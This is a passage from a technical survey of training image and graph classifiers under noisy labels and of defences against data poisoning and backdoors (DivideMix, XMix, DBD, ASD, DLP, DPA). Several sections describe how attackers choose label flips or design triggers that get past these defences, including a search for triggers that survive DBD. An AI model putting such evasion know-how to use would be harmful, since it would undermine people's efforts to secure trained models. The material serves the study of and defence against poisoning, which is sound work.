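where $p$ is the network's average prediction for two altered copies of the image. Say there are two classes, the clean probability is 0.6, the stated label is $(1, 0)$ and the prediction is $(0.1, 0.9)$. The corrected label is $(0.64, 0.36)$. DivideMix then sharpens it, which means raising each value to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At the usual temperature $T=0.5$ this squares the values, giving about $(0.76, 0.24)$.

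The stated label still has the most weight here, although the network gave it a probability of only 0.1. This is because step 3 keeps a label only if $w$ is at least 0.5, so a kept label always has at least half the weight. Correction can weaken it but can't give another class more weight. If $w$ is below 0.5, the method discards the stated label and uses the sharpened average of both networks' predictions instead.

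Step 5 comes from MixMatch, a semi-supervised method from 2019. It blends each image $x_1$ with another image $x_2$, chosen at random from the labelled and unlabelled images in the batch, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$x' = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad y' = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Since $\lambda$ and the partner change each time, the network rarely trains on the same blend twice, which makes a single wrong label harder to memorise. The loss is cross-entropy when $x_1$ has a label and squared error when its label is a guess. Squared error between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, so a wrong guess has limited influence, as with the bounded losses described earlier. A further penalty keeps the network from assigning every example to one class.

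### Results on random, systematic and natural noise

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten epochs. M-correction is an earlier method that also fits a mixture model to the losses and blends images.

| Data and noise | Labels actually wrong | Cross-entropy | M-correction | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 18% | 82.7 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 45% | 57.9 | 91.9 | 94.4 |
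| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 72% | 26.1 | 86.6 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% random | 81% | 16.8 | 68.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% systematic | about 20% | 72.3 | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 49.5% | 37.3 | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% random | 89% | 3.5 | 20.5 | 31.0 |

The second column differs from the first because Li, Socher and Hoi replaced labels with a random choice from all the classes, including the true one. The difference matters at high rates. When they replaced 80% of CIFAR-10 labels only with wrong ones, accuracy was 79.8%, much closer to the "90%" row than to the "80%" row.

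The gains are smaller on some datasets with natural label errors. Clothing1M contains a million images from shopping websites, with labels taken from keywords in the surrounding text. Li and Zhu put its noise rate at about 38.5%. DivideMix reached 74.8% accuracy on it, compared with 69.2% for cross-entropy and 73.5% for the best earlier method. The gain was larger on 50 classes of WebVision, a collection of web images with about 20% noise, where DivideMix reached 77.3%, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier method.

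Li, Socher and Hoi gave the squared-error loss on guessed labels a weight of zero on both datasets, and also on CIFAR-10 with 20% random noise or 40% systematic noise. With this weight at zero, the images without labels affected training mainly as the minor part of blends with labelled images. These results therefore come more from selecting, correcting and blending than from learning directly from guessed labels. They used a positive weight only under heavier random noise or with 100 classes, and chose the weight for each CIFAR experiment with a small validation set.

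They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing label correction lowered accuracy most under systematic noise, from 92.1% to 86.3%. At 20% random noise, accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 95.5%. The simplest version, a single network with the original MixMatch, got 68.6% on CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, about the same as M-correction.

### How wrong guesses reinforce themselves

Semi-supervised learning trains a network on its own predictions, so an early mistake can grow. Sharpening those predictions at temperature 0.5 squares the odds. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.60 for an unlabelled image, the training target becomes 0.69. If the network learns to match each target, the next two are 0.84 and 0.96. The network can therefore become nearly certain of the wrong class without any new evidence, unless training on other images corrects the prediction.

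Wrong labels that survive the division cause a similar loop. The network fits the wrong label, its loss falls, and it looks cleaner at the next division. DivideMix uses two networks for the same reason as Co-teaching: one can reject a wrong label that the other has memorised. This protection fails when both networks make the same mistake. If each accepted a random 10% of the wrong labels, both would accept only 1% of them, but if their errors coincided, both would accept 10%. The two networks differ in their starting weights, batch order and data division, but they train on the same images and wrong labels.

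Adding a second network improved accuracy modestly in the experiments. On CIFAR-100 with 90% noise, accuracy was 31.0% for the full method, 29.2% when only one of the two networks made the test predictions, and 27.2% for a single network that divided its own data. Roughly half the gain therefore came from averaging the two networks' predictions at test time, and the rest from having each network divide the other's data.

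*XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well DivideMix picks out correct labels on CIFAR-10. Of the labels it kept, 95% were correct at 50% random noise, but only 39% were correct at 90% noise. DivideMix could still reach about 75% accuracy at 90% noise because random errors spread over the nine wrong classes and cancel out, unlike systematic errors.

Splitting labels by loss can also fail for rare classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) measured losses on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, with 20% input-dependent noise. In the largest class, correctly labelled images mostly had lower losses than mislabelled ones. In two of the small classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images. Splitting by loss would delete the correct labels in those small classes, and the networks would then have to predict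 new labels with few correct examples to learn from. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) recovers some correct labels that a loss threshold rejects by tracking how the network's confidence in each label changes during training.

The method also needs enough good labels to start from. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) calls semi-supervised methods generally the most effective against noisy labels, but found that they did poorly when most images had no label and the few available labels were noisy. If an image belongs to none of the classes, any label guessed for it is wrong. For such images, Sun and colleagues train the network only on which classes an image does *not* belong to. They also object to computing every example's loss before each epoch, which requires a lot of computation on large datasets.

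An image may have several labels, only some of them wrong, such as a satellite image with a correct label for forest and a wrong one for water. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Burgert, Henkel and Demir, 2026) therefore handles each label separately. The method keeps a label that the network's prediction supports, temporarily ignores it if the prediction is uncertain, and reverses it if the network predicts the opposite with high confidence.

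### Learning the images before the labels

DivideMix depends on a warm-up in which the networks train on every label, including the wrong ones. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) points out that this can easily lead to overfitting when the noise is extreme. If the networks have memorised many wrong labels, the losses no longer separate them from correct ones.

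Contrast to Divide, a 2021 method, first trains the encoder on the same images with contrastive self-supervised learning. DivideMix, or another method for noisy labels, then starts from that encoder, so images of the same class tend to have similar representations before the warm-up begins. Burgert and colleagues credit this pre-training with reducing memorisation during the warm-up and better separating clean from noisy examples under severe noise.

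Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, tested how much the pre-training achieves on its own. They trained an encoder on the unlabelled training images for up to 100 epochs, then trained the whole network on the noisy labels for 10 epochs with no special protection against noise. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Human" labels come from the online workers in the study by Wei and colleagues. Where labels are replaced at random here, the new label is always wrong.

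| Wrong labels | No pre-training | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Pre-trained on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% random | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% random | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% random | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% random | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| About 10% human | 81.1 | – | 85.5 |
| About 40% human | 72.7 | – | 78.7 |

Pre-training on the same images raised accuracy by about 5 points even with clean labels, so only gains beyond that count as robustness to noise. The gain was 30 points with 80% random noise, but only 6 points with 40% human errors, hardly more than with clean labels. Similarly, on CIFAR-100 the gain was 3.2 points with clean labels and 3.7 with 40% human errors. Pre-training for the human labels lasted 50 epochs instead of 100, but Szczecina and colleagues found little further benefit after about 50. Pre-training improved the network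 overall but did little to reduce the harm from human mistakes. One likely reason is that the trucks and automobiles that people confuse also have similar representations in an encoder trained without labels.

On Clothing1M, a network pre-trained for only 20 epochs on the dataset's own images outperformed one pre-trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Szczecina and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks memorised wrong labels more slowly over 100 epochs of training, so the choice of when to stop matters less.

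Pre-training alone doesn't replace a method like DivideMix. In the comparison by Li, Lu and colleagues, DivideMix reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of which were wrong. However, it trained for 300 epochs, while Szczecina and colleagues' networks trained with labels for only 10.

### XMix and extreme noise

XMix uses self-supervised features throughout the process, not just as a starting point. An encoder trained without labels finds each image's ten nearest neighbours, and XMix uses them in three ways:

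- It estimates the noise rate from how often neighbours share a label, so the user doesn't have to supply it. At 50% random noise with ten classes, two images of the same true class have the same label about 33% of the time, compared with 100% if all labels are correct. The estimate is rough and only has to choose between a few preset configurations.
- When the loss criterion accepts an image as clean, XMix also accepts neighbours with the same label. For the class with the fewest accepted images, it searches twice as many neighbours.
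- It guesses a missing label from the network's predictions for the neighbours, giving double weight to those it has accepted as clean.

Li, Lu and colleagues added these steps to DivideMix and to ProMix, a stronger method from 2023. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data and noise | DivideMix | DivideMix with XMix | ProMix | ProMix with XMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% random | 76.0 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 95.9 |
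| CIFAR-10, 95% random | 51.3 | 85.2 | 55.1 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 98% random | 17.2 | 41.4 | 42.0 | 56.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 95% random | 7.7 | 17.3 | 8.5 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human | 92.6 | – | 96.3 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human | 71.1 | – | 73.8 | 74.2 |

An accuracy of 92.7% with "95% noise" is possible only because random replacement sometimes restores the true label. On CIFAR-10, 14.5% of the labels are still correct at that rate, while each wrong class gets 9.5%. This five-point lead is enough to identify the class when averaged over many similar images.

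XMix improves accuracy by keeping more labels, including many wrong ones. At 90% noise, DivideMix alone kept 77% of the correct labels, and adding XMix raised this to 99%. The share of kept labels that were correct fell from 39% to 26%, yet accuracy rose by 15 points. When wrong labels are random, losing correct labels apparently does more harm than keeping extra wrong ones.

The comparison slightly favours XMix because its usual encoder, DINOv2, was pretrained on a large outside collection of images. With SimCLR, a simpler self-supervised method, XMix kept most of its gain over DivideMix, reaching 87.2% accuracy at 90% noise. Without the neighbours in the selection step, accuracy fell to 82.3%.

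On natural label errors, XMix's gains over ProMix were at most half a percentage point in the table, and 0.3 points on ANIMAL-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals with about 8% noise. On WebVision, three other recent methods beat XMix by more than a point. The natural datasets in these tests had noise rates of 8% to 40%, far from the range where XMix helps most.

### Labels flipped by an attacker

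Random label errors are scattered and partly cancel out, but an attacker can choose flips that are concentrated and don't cancel out. Researchers were concerned about this before deep learning became common. Goldblum and colleagues describe work from 2011 that flipped chosen labels in the training data of support vector machines and succeeded even against versions trained to be robust. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed an efficient way to choose harmful flips and a defence that finds suspicious examples and relabels them.

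DivideMix could make some attacks worse. It treats low loss as a sign of a correct label, but *BadLabel* chooses flips that make the losses on wrong and correct labels hard to tell apart, so the mixture can't reliably divide the data. In the worst case, an attacker flips 40% of the labels and the mixture assigns the flipped ones to the low-loss curve. DivideMix would then keep the wrong labels, delete the correct ones, and use a network trained on the wrong labels to predict replacements. Ordinary training would at least use the 60% of labels that were correct. A second network wouldn't help if the flips caused the same errors in both.

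*BadLabel* found that its label flips are hard for existing noisy-label methods to handle. Its defence, Robust DivideMix, keeps DivideMix's semi-supervised stage but applies the label perturbation described earlier before dividing the data. The defence therefore fixes a weakness in how DivideMix decides which labels to trust.

More detailed results come from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. They combine each node's features with those of its neighbours. Only a few nodes have labels, so each flipped label can affect many unlabelled nodes. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) compares several defences against two attacks, NTK and SMulti, which choose the labels to flip by approximating how a neural network would train on the flipped labels.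 The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora ML, a citation network. PIGNN, RTGNN and CRGNN were designed for random label noise, and CP and CoLAT for attacks.

| Training method | No flips | NTK, 10% | NTK, 20% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7 | 64.7 | 53.8 | 66.7 | 49.3 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 67.3 | 51.6 | 74.5 | 69.1 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 58.9 | 47.8 | 57.4 | 51.5 |
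| CRGNN | 80.9 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 62.1 | 49.3 |
| CP | 81.2 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 69.7 | 58.0 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 78.8 | 74.7 |

Flipping 10% of the labels here, or 28 labels, lowered ordinary training's score by 16 to 18 points. Under the NTK attack at 20%, the three defences against random noise improved on ordinary training by at most half a point. PIGNN did help considerably against SMulti, so a defence against random noise can also protect against some flips an attacker chooses, but a defender can't assume that it will.

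Bissessur and colleagues' defence, CoLAT, trains a second network to give linked nodes similar representations if they have the same label and different ones if they don't. It finds the labelled nodes that fit worst with their neighbours, changes their labels to the class to which the classifier currently gives the lowest probability, trains on the result and repeats. With 30% of labels flipped, CoLAT improved on ordinary training by 7 points against NTK and 32 against SMulti. Selecting nodes by the classifier's loss instead reduced these gains to only 0.4 and about 5 points. This agrees with the evidence from images that loss is a poor way to find labels an attacker has chosen.

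In one run with 28 flipped labels, CoLAT improved accuracy by 12 points even though the number of wrong labels rose to 31. It restored 10 of the flipped labels to the correct class and gave 7 others a different wrong label, but it also changed 13 correct labels to wrong ones. The improvement therefore doesn't come mainly from cleaning the labels. The new errors apparently did less damage than the attacker's, and training on changing errors made the classifier less sensitive to any one set of them.

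These experiments are limited evidence about DivideMix because none of the defences divides the data by loss and relabels it as DivideMix does. The attacks also came from earlier papers, so they weren't designed to get past CoLAT. CoLAT relies on linked nodes usually having the same class, and it gave no improvement against NTK on a network of actors, where linked nodes often have different classes.

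Images have no links, but neighbours in a self-supervised feature space could play the same role, as they do in XMix. If an attacker flipped isolated labels, each would conflict with the labels of its neighbours. The attacker could avoid this by giving every image in a small cluster the same wrong label. Once XMix accepted one of them as clean, it would also accept neighbours with the same label, and their agreement would make the noise rate look low. Li, Lu and colleagues tested only random, systematic and natural errors, which rarely produce such clusters. Limiting the damage from any choice of flips requires a guarantee that holds however plausible the labels look. Voting among separately trained models can provide one for a small number of flips.

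## Training without labels first to prevent backdoors

DivideMix starts by training on every label, and a network can already learn a backdoor in those first epochs. Withholding the labels until the encoder has finished training avoids this. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) built a defence on this idea in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, after looking at where a network places poisoned images in its feature space.

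The experiment used CIFAR-10 images poisoned by two attacks. One adds a small square to images and changes their labels, and the other leaves the labels correct. After supervised training, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster under both attacks. After self-supervised training on the same images without labels, the poisoned images lay close to ordinary images of their true class. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but the defence's results are consistent with the pattern.

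### How labels make a trigger stand out

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) explains the effect with a linear model that gives class $s$ the score $x\cdot w_s$. Suppose that after training, every example's stated label is ahead of the other labels by at least $\tau$. For a frog $x$ labelled "frog" and a copy with the trigger $\Delta$ labelled "cat", this means

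$$x\cdot(w_{\text{frog}}-w_{\text{cat}})\ge\tau, \qquad (x+\Delta)\cdot(w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{frog}})\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\Delta\cdot(w_{\text{cat}}-w_{\text{frog}})\ge 2\tau$. The frog's own features need to favour "frog" by only $\tau$, but the trigger must favour "cat" by at least $2\tau$ to outweigh them. Only the changed label forces the model to give the trigger so much weight. Training without labels gives the clean and poisoned images similar representations because the images are nearly identical. The poisoned frog's representation is then close to those of other frogs, so its "cat" label resembles label noise.

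Contrastive training also damages many triggers, because it crops, recolours and blurs the copies that the encoder has to match. Suppose each crop keeps a 24×24 piece of a 32×32 image. Only four of the 81 possible positions include any part of a 2×2 trigger in the corner. Both copies therefore contain part of it in only about one in 400 pairs, so a feature that detects the trigger would hardly ever help the encoder match them. Cropping can't be the whole explanation, though, because the defence worked just as well with the trigger in the centre of the image, where such a crop would always keep it.

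### One image through the three stages

Suppose an attacker adds a small square to 2,500 of the 50,000 training images and labels them "cat". One of them shows a frog. The defence, DBD, handles it as follows:

1. Train the encoder without labels. Huang and colleagues used SimCLR for 100 epochs. The frog's representation ends up among those of the other frogs.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a classifier on top of it for ten epochs, using all the labels. About 5% of frogs carry the label "cat", so a classifier that recognises only the frog gives "cat" a probability of about 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is then 3.0 on the poisoned frog and 0.05 on a correctly labelled one. Rank all examples by loss and keep the labels of the lower half.
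3. Fine-tune the whole network with MixMatch, treating the other half as unlabelled, and rank the examples again after every epoch. The poisoned frog has lost its label, so the network guesses "frog". Training on this guess teaches the network that a frog with a square is still a frog.

Stage 2 trains the classifier with symmetric cross-entropy, which widened the gap between the losses of poisoned and clean images. For any one classifier, though, both symmetric and ordinary cross-entropy fall as the probability of the stated label rises, so they rank the examples identically. The benefit must therefore come from training with symmetric cross-entropy, which makes the classifier fit wrong labels less.

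The 25,000 examples in the lower half, which kept their labels, included only 6 to 38 poisoned ones, depending on the attack, while a random half would have contained 625 or more. Even a few dozen can be dangerous, since about 18 remaining poisoned examples were enough for one attack to survive the spectral signatures defence. One likely reason they did little harm here is that training on the other poisoned images without their labels taught the network to ignore the trigger.

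### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues tested four attacks. The patch attack is BadNets, the blended attack overlays a faint picture or noise pattern, and WaNet warps the image slightly. The label-consistent attack is a clean-label attack that perturbs images of the target class to make their own content harder to learn, then adds a patch. The first three attacks poisoned 5% of the data, and the label-consistent attack poisoned 2.5%. The table gives percentages. The tests on ImageNet used 30 of its classes.

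| Data and attack | Accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Accuracy, DBD | Attack success, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94.9 | 100 | 92.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 94.1 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.3 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.5 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, patch | 80.2 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, blended | 82.1 | 95.6 | 81.6 | 0.2 |
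| ImageNet, WaNet | 81.0 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 0.3 |

The defence lowered accuracy by two to three and a half points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on ImageNet. On photographs of 30 people's faces, it kept the success rate of the first three attacks at 0.2% or below. It also prevented the backdoor on CIFAR-10 when 20% of the images were poisoned. Huang and colleagues warn that keeping the labels of too many examples could restore the backdoor.

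Spectral signatures did much worse in the comparison. When set to expect at most 1,000 poisons, the filter discarded 15,000 CIFAR-10 images but left 1,186 of the 2,500 patch poisons, and the attack still succeeded almost every time. The comparison is a little unfair because that limit was well below the true number of poisons.

They also removed or replaced parts of DBD. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four attacks on CIFAR-10, then each attack's success rate, all in per cent.

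| Version | Accuracy | Patch | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBD with a supervised encoder | 82–94 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Stages 1 and 2 only, ordinary cross-entropy | 80–82 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Stages 1 and 2 only, symmetric cross-entropy | 81–82 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, with the classifier tuned on credible examples | 77–79 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
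| Full DBD | 91–92 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Most of the protection comes from the self-supervised encoder. If the encoder was trained with labels, ranking the examples and deleting half the labels afterwards achieves nothing. Symmetric cross-entropy made a clear difference only against the blended attack. The fine-tuning in stage 3 mainly restores accuracy, and it probably lowers the attack's success rate partly because a more accurate classifier gives fewer images the attacker's label by mistake. A classifier with 82% accuracy misclassifies 18% of images, and if these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, 2% of images would get the attacker's label even without a backdoor.

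Replacing SimCLR with another self-supervised method, either MoCo-V2 or BYOL, gave similar results. So did replacing the noise-robust loss in stage 2 with either of two others, one of which was generalised cross-entropy.

### When the encoder keeps the trigger

Stage 2 is a weak point because the classifier trains on every label. If the encoder has kept any feature that reveals the trigger, that feature predicts "cat" better than anything else in the picture. The poisoned images then get low losses and keep their labels, and fine-tuning builds the backdoor into the whole network. We therefore expect DBD to either stop an attack almost completely or fail almost completely.

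Two groups have rerun DBD while developing rival defences. In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), it kept the attack success rate below 2% against all six attacks on CIFAR-10, including SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to images. In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks on each of three datasets, and the results split as expected. The success rate was below 1% in 13 of the 18 cases, 9.8% in one, and 99.9% or 100% in the other four.

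The four failures involved two attacks. The input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on a traffic-sign dataset. The blended attack succeeded on the traffic-sign dataset and on ImageNet. Its trigger covers the whole image, so every crop contains part of it and an encoder can use it to match two copies of the same image. But DBD stopped the blended attack on CIFAR-10, so a trigger that survives cropping doesn't always defeat the defence.

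The blended result on ImageNet also contradicts the original paper, which reported a success rate of 0.2% for the same kind of trigger. Gao and colleagues blame the ten epochs of training on all the labels in stage 2, but Huang and colleagues also trained this way. A more obvious difference is that the rerun trained the encoder for 1,000 epochs instead of 100, which may have given it time to learn the trigger, though neither paper tests this.

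An attacker can also target the encoder directly. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which showing a patch to a backdoored encoder raised the number of images wrongly assigned to one class from about 6 to 573. *DEFUSE* (2026) treats poisoned unlabelled data as a standard threat to self-supervised encoders. Stage 3 is similarly exposed because it also trains on unlabelled images. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) reports that when an attacker targets semi-supervised learning itself, the usual signs of a backdoor, such as separate clusters and differences in loss, disappear.

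### Clean labels and hard classes

DBD finds poisons because their labels differ from their neighbours' labels, which should not be the case for a clean-label poison. The label-consistent attack is a partial exception. Its perturbations make a cat look like other classes to a network, although people still see a cat. Huang and colleagues suggest that the encoder therefore scatters these images among the other classes, where the label "cat" differs from the labels around it.

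The paper's figures suggest that this signal is weak. A quarter of the images in the target class were poisoned, and the share was only 33% among the 2,250 with the highest losses. Discarding those 2,250 left more than 500 poisoned images among the other 2,750. Yet the lower-loss half of the whole dataset contained only 13 poisoned images.

Both figures can be right if the lower half contained few images of the target class. That class was cats, which are among the hardest images in CIFAR-10 to classify, so even clean ones tend to have high losses. The attacker's choice of target may have helped the defence, and more poisoned images might have got through if the target had been an easier class, such as trucks. Huang and colleagues used the same target in all their main tests.

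Gao and colleagues found related evidence when testing their own defence method. When its second stage chose an equal number of low-loss images from each class, more poisoned images from the target class kept their labels, and a patch attack with 20% poisoning defeated the method. Ranking all the images together by loss prevented this.

### Adaptive splitting

The ASD defence starts with labels for only ten verified images per class and treats all other images as unlabelled. It then gradually restores labels while training with MixMatch. For the first 60 epochs on CIFAR-10, it restores the labels of ten more low-loss images per class every five epochs. From epoch 60 to 90, it uses the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest losses. Restoring labels too quickly in the first stage let many poisoned images into the labelled set, especially those from WaNet and the label-consistent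 attack.

By epoch 90, the network has learned most clean images but not the backdoor, so poisoned images have high losses. Hard clean images also have high losses, and leaving them out limits accuracy to about 80%. To tell the two apart, ASD makes a temporary copy of the network, trains part of it on all the labels for one epoch, and measures how far each image's loss falls. A poisoned image's loss might fall from 4.0 to 0.1 because a trigger is easy to learn, while a hard clean image's loss might fall only to 3.5. ASD keeps the labels of the half of the images whose losses fell least, discards the copy, and repeats this every epoch.

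ASD partly answers the earlier question of whether a defender should remove the examples with the highest or the lowest loss, because it looks for examples whose loss is high and then falls quickly.

The table gives accuracy / attack success rate in per cent, averaged over six attacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) isolates low-loss examples early and then makes the model unlearn them.

| Defence | Trusted images | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet, 30 classes |
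|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | 88.7 / 2.1 | 95.9 / 0.6 | 80.2 / 0.5 |
| DBD | None | 91.5 / 17.0 | 90.8 / 33.4 | 82.0 / 18.4 |
| ASD | 10 per class | 93.3 / 1.1 | 97.0 / 0.1 | 82.7 / 0.3 |

DBD's high averages come almost entirely from its four complete failures. The figures for ABL are too favourable, because Gao and colleagues chose its best setting separately for each attack. With another setting, the patch attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time instead of 1.1% of the time, and a defender who didn't know the attack couldn't have told which setting to use.

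ASD depends heavily on its trusted images. With only one per class, the blended attack and WaNet succeeded 99% of the time. ASD tolerated up to three poisoned images among the 100 trusted ones, but with four, the blended and label-consistent attacks succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. Poisoned images carry the target label, so these were presumably four of the ten trusted images labelled "cat". Where no verified images from the dataset exist, a variant of ASD starts from 100 clean ImageNet images instead, and this variant kept attack success rates on CIFAR-10 between 2.4% and 3.5%.

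ASD was also faster, taking 9,990 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 45,850 for DBD. However, DBD spent 30,000 of those seconds training its encoder for 1,000 epochs. With 100 epochs, DBD would take about 18,850 seconds in total, close to the 18,988 that *Training with More Confidence* measured, and ASD would be about twice as fast rather than four times. ABL took only 3,200 seconds, excluding any search for a good setting.

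### Learning the backdoor first, then removing it

Some later defences let the backdoor form and then remove it. *DLP* trains on all the labels for ten epochs, by which time the network has learned the trigger well but the ordinary task poorly. It then uses entropy to measure how uncertain each prediction is. The 1% of images with the most certain predictions are probably poisoned, so DLP makes the network unlearn them by training it to raise their loss. The 1% with the least certain predictions are probably clean, so DLP keeps their labels and treats the rest as unlabelled data for semi-supervised fine-tuning.

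A patch attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of 99.96% after the first stage, 0.08% after unlearning and 0.24% at the end. Accuracy at the same points was 75.5%, 61.2% and 93.1%. Without the unlearning stage, the success rate hardly fell, which agrees with the DBD ablation's finding that deleting labels doesn't remove a backdoor the network has already learned.

DLP needs no trusted data, and even when half the training set was poisoned, the attack succeeded only 3.7% of the time. But DLP relies on the network learning the trigger faster than everything else. According to the DLP paper, the method hardly works against attacks with several target classes, where this difference in learning speed doesn't appear. The paper reports no tests against adaptive attacks and no comparison with DBD or ASD.

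*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) relabels suspected poisoned samples and trains on them again. Across eight attacks, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 0.33% to 0.03% and raised accuracy from 84.3% to 86.7%.

More recent work keeps the labels and tries to divert the backdoor into a removable part of the network. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add a small side branch that connects the input almost directly to the classifier. In the first epochs, this branch learned the backdoor better than the main network did, but learned the ordinary classes less well. Further loss terms push the two branches to represent and classify each image differently, and the defender deletes the side branch after training. The method, called TR, needs no trusted data or separate self-supervised stage.

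Zhu and colleagues report that TR beat ten earlier defences in tests with ten attacks. They also say it could fail if a trigger is too complex for the small branch to learn early, because the main network may then learn it instead. DBD and ASD don't depend on a simple trigger in this way, although ASD's last stage assumes that the network can learn the trigger quickly.

### Attackers who know the defence

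Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who trains an encoder on the clean dataset and then designs a trigger that makes poisoned images cluster together, far from every class. The trigger could change the whole image by any amount. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training but 1.0% of the time against DBD. They attribute this to the trigger working on the attacker's encoder but not on the newly trained one.

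Gao and colleagues designed a trigger against ASD's last stage. It keeps the gradients of poisoned images small on a clean network, so their losses should fall slowly. They ran the attack on all three defences, with different limits on how much the trigger could change each pixel. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Limit on the trigger | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
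| 8/255 | 99.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 16/255 | 99.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 32/255 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The strongest version of the attack was designed to defeat ASD but left it unharmed and broke DBD instead. A second attack on ASD, which moved the poisoned images' features towards the target class, succeeded only 1.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues think ASD resists these attacks because its labelled set and network keep changing during training, so a trigger fitted to the network at one stage doesn't suit it later.

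Neither group tested Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, the attacks that defeated SPECTRE by leaving some triggered images correctly labelled. The mislabelled images in those attacks would still have different labels from their neighbours in a self-supervised encoder's feature space, so DBD might stop these attacks.

All of these attackers fitted the trigger to a single network they had trained in advance. A more determined attacker could fit it to several encoders at once, or run the defence on a range of candidate triggers and release one that survives. Each trial against DBD would take about five hours at the speeds above, but the search might be short, since the unmodified input-aware attack already succeeded every time on two datasets.

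## Guarantees from voting among separately trained models

A certificate guarantees that no search for a surviving poison can succeed within a stated number of changes to the training data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such a certificate from a simple procedure, DPA:

1. Compute a number (a hash) from each training example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Divide it by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
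2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Let every network vote on the test input. The class with the most votes wins, and ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

### Counting the votes an attacker can change

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, no set of $\rho$ or fewer insertions and removals can change the answer, where

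$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

and $t_{c'}$ is 1 if class $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the winner has 150 votes and the runner-up 60. After 45 changes, the attacker can at best make it 105 each. If ties go to the winner, the answer survives all 45, and if they go to the runner-up, it survives 44. Altering an image counts as two changes, because the new version may land in a different part from the original. A certificate of 45 therefore covers only 22 altered images.

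The argument fails if one example can influence several parts. For instance, if images were assigned to parts by their position in the file, an image inserted at the front would move every other image to a different part. Levine and Feizi also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed for training, so that each network depends only on which images its part contains.

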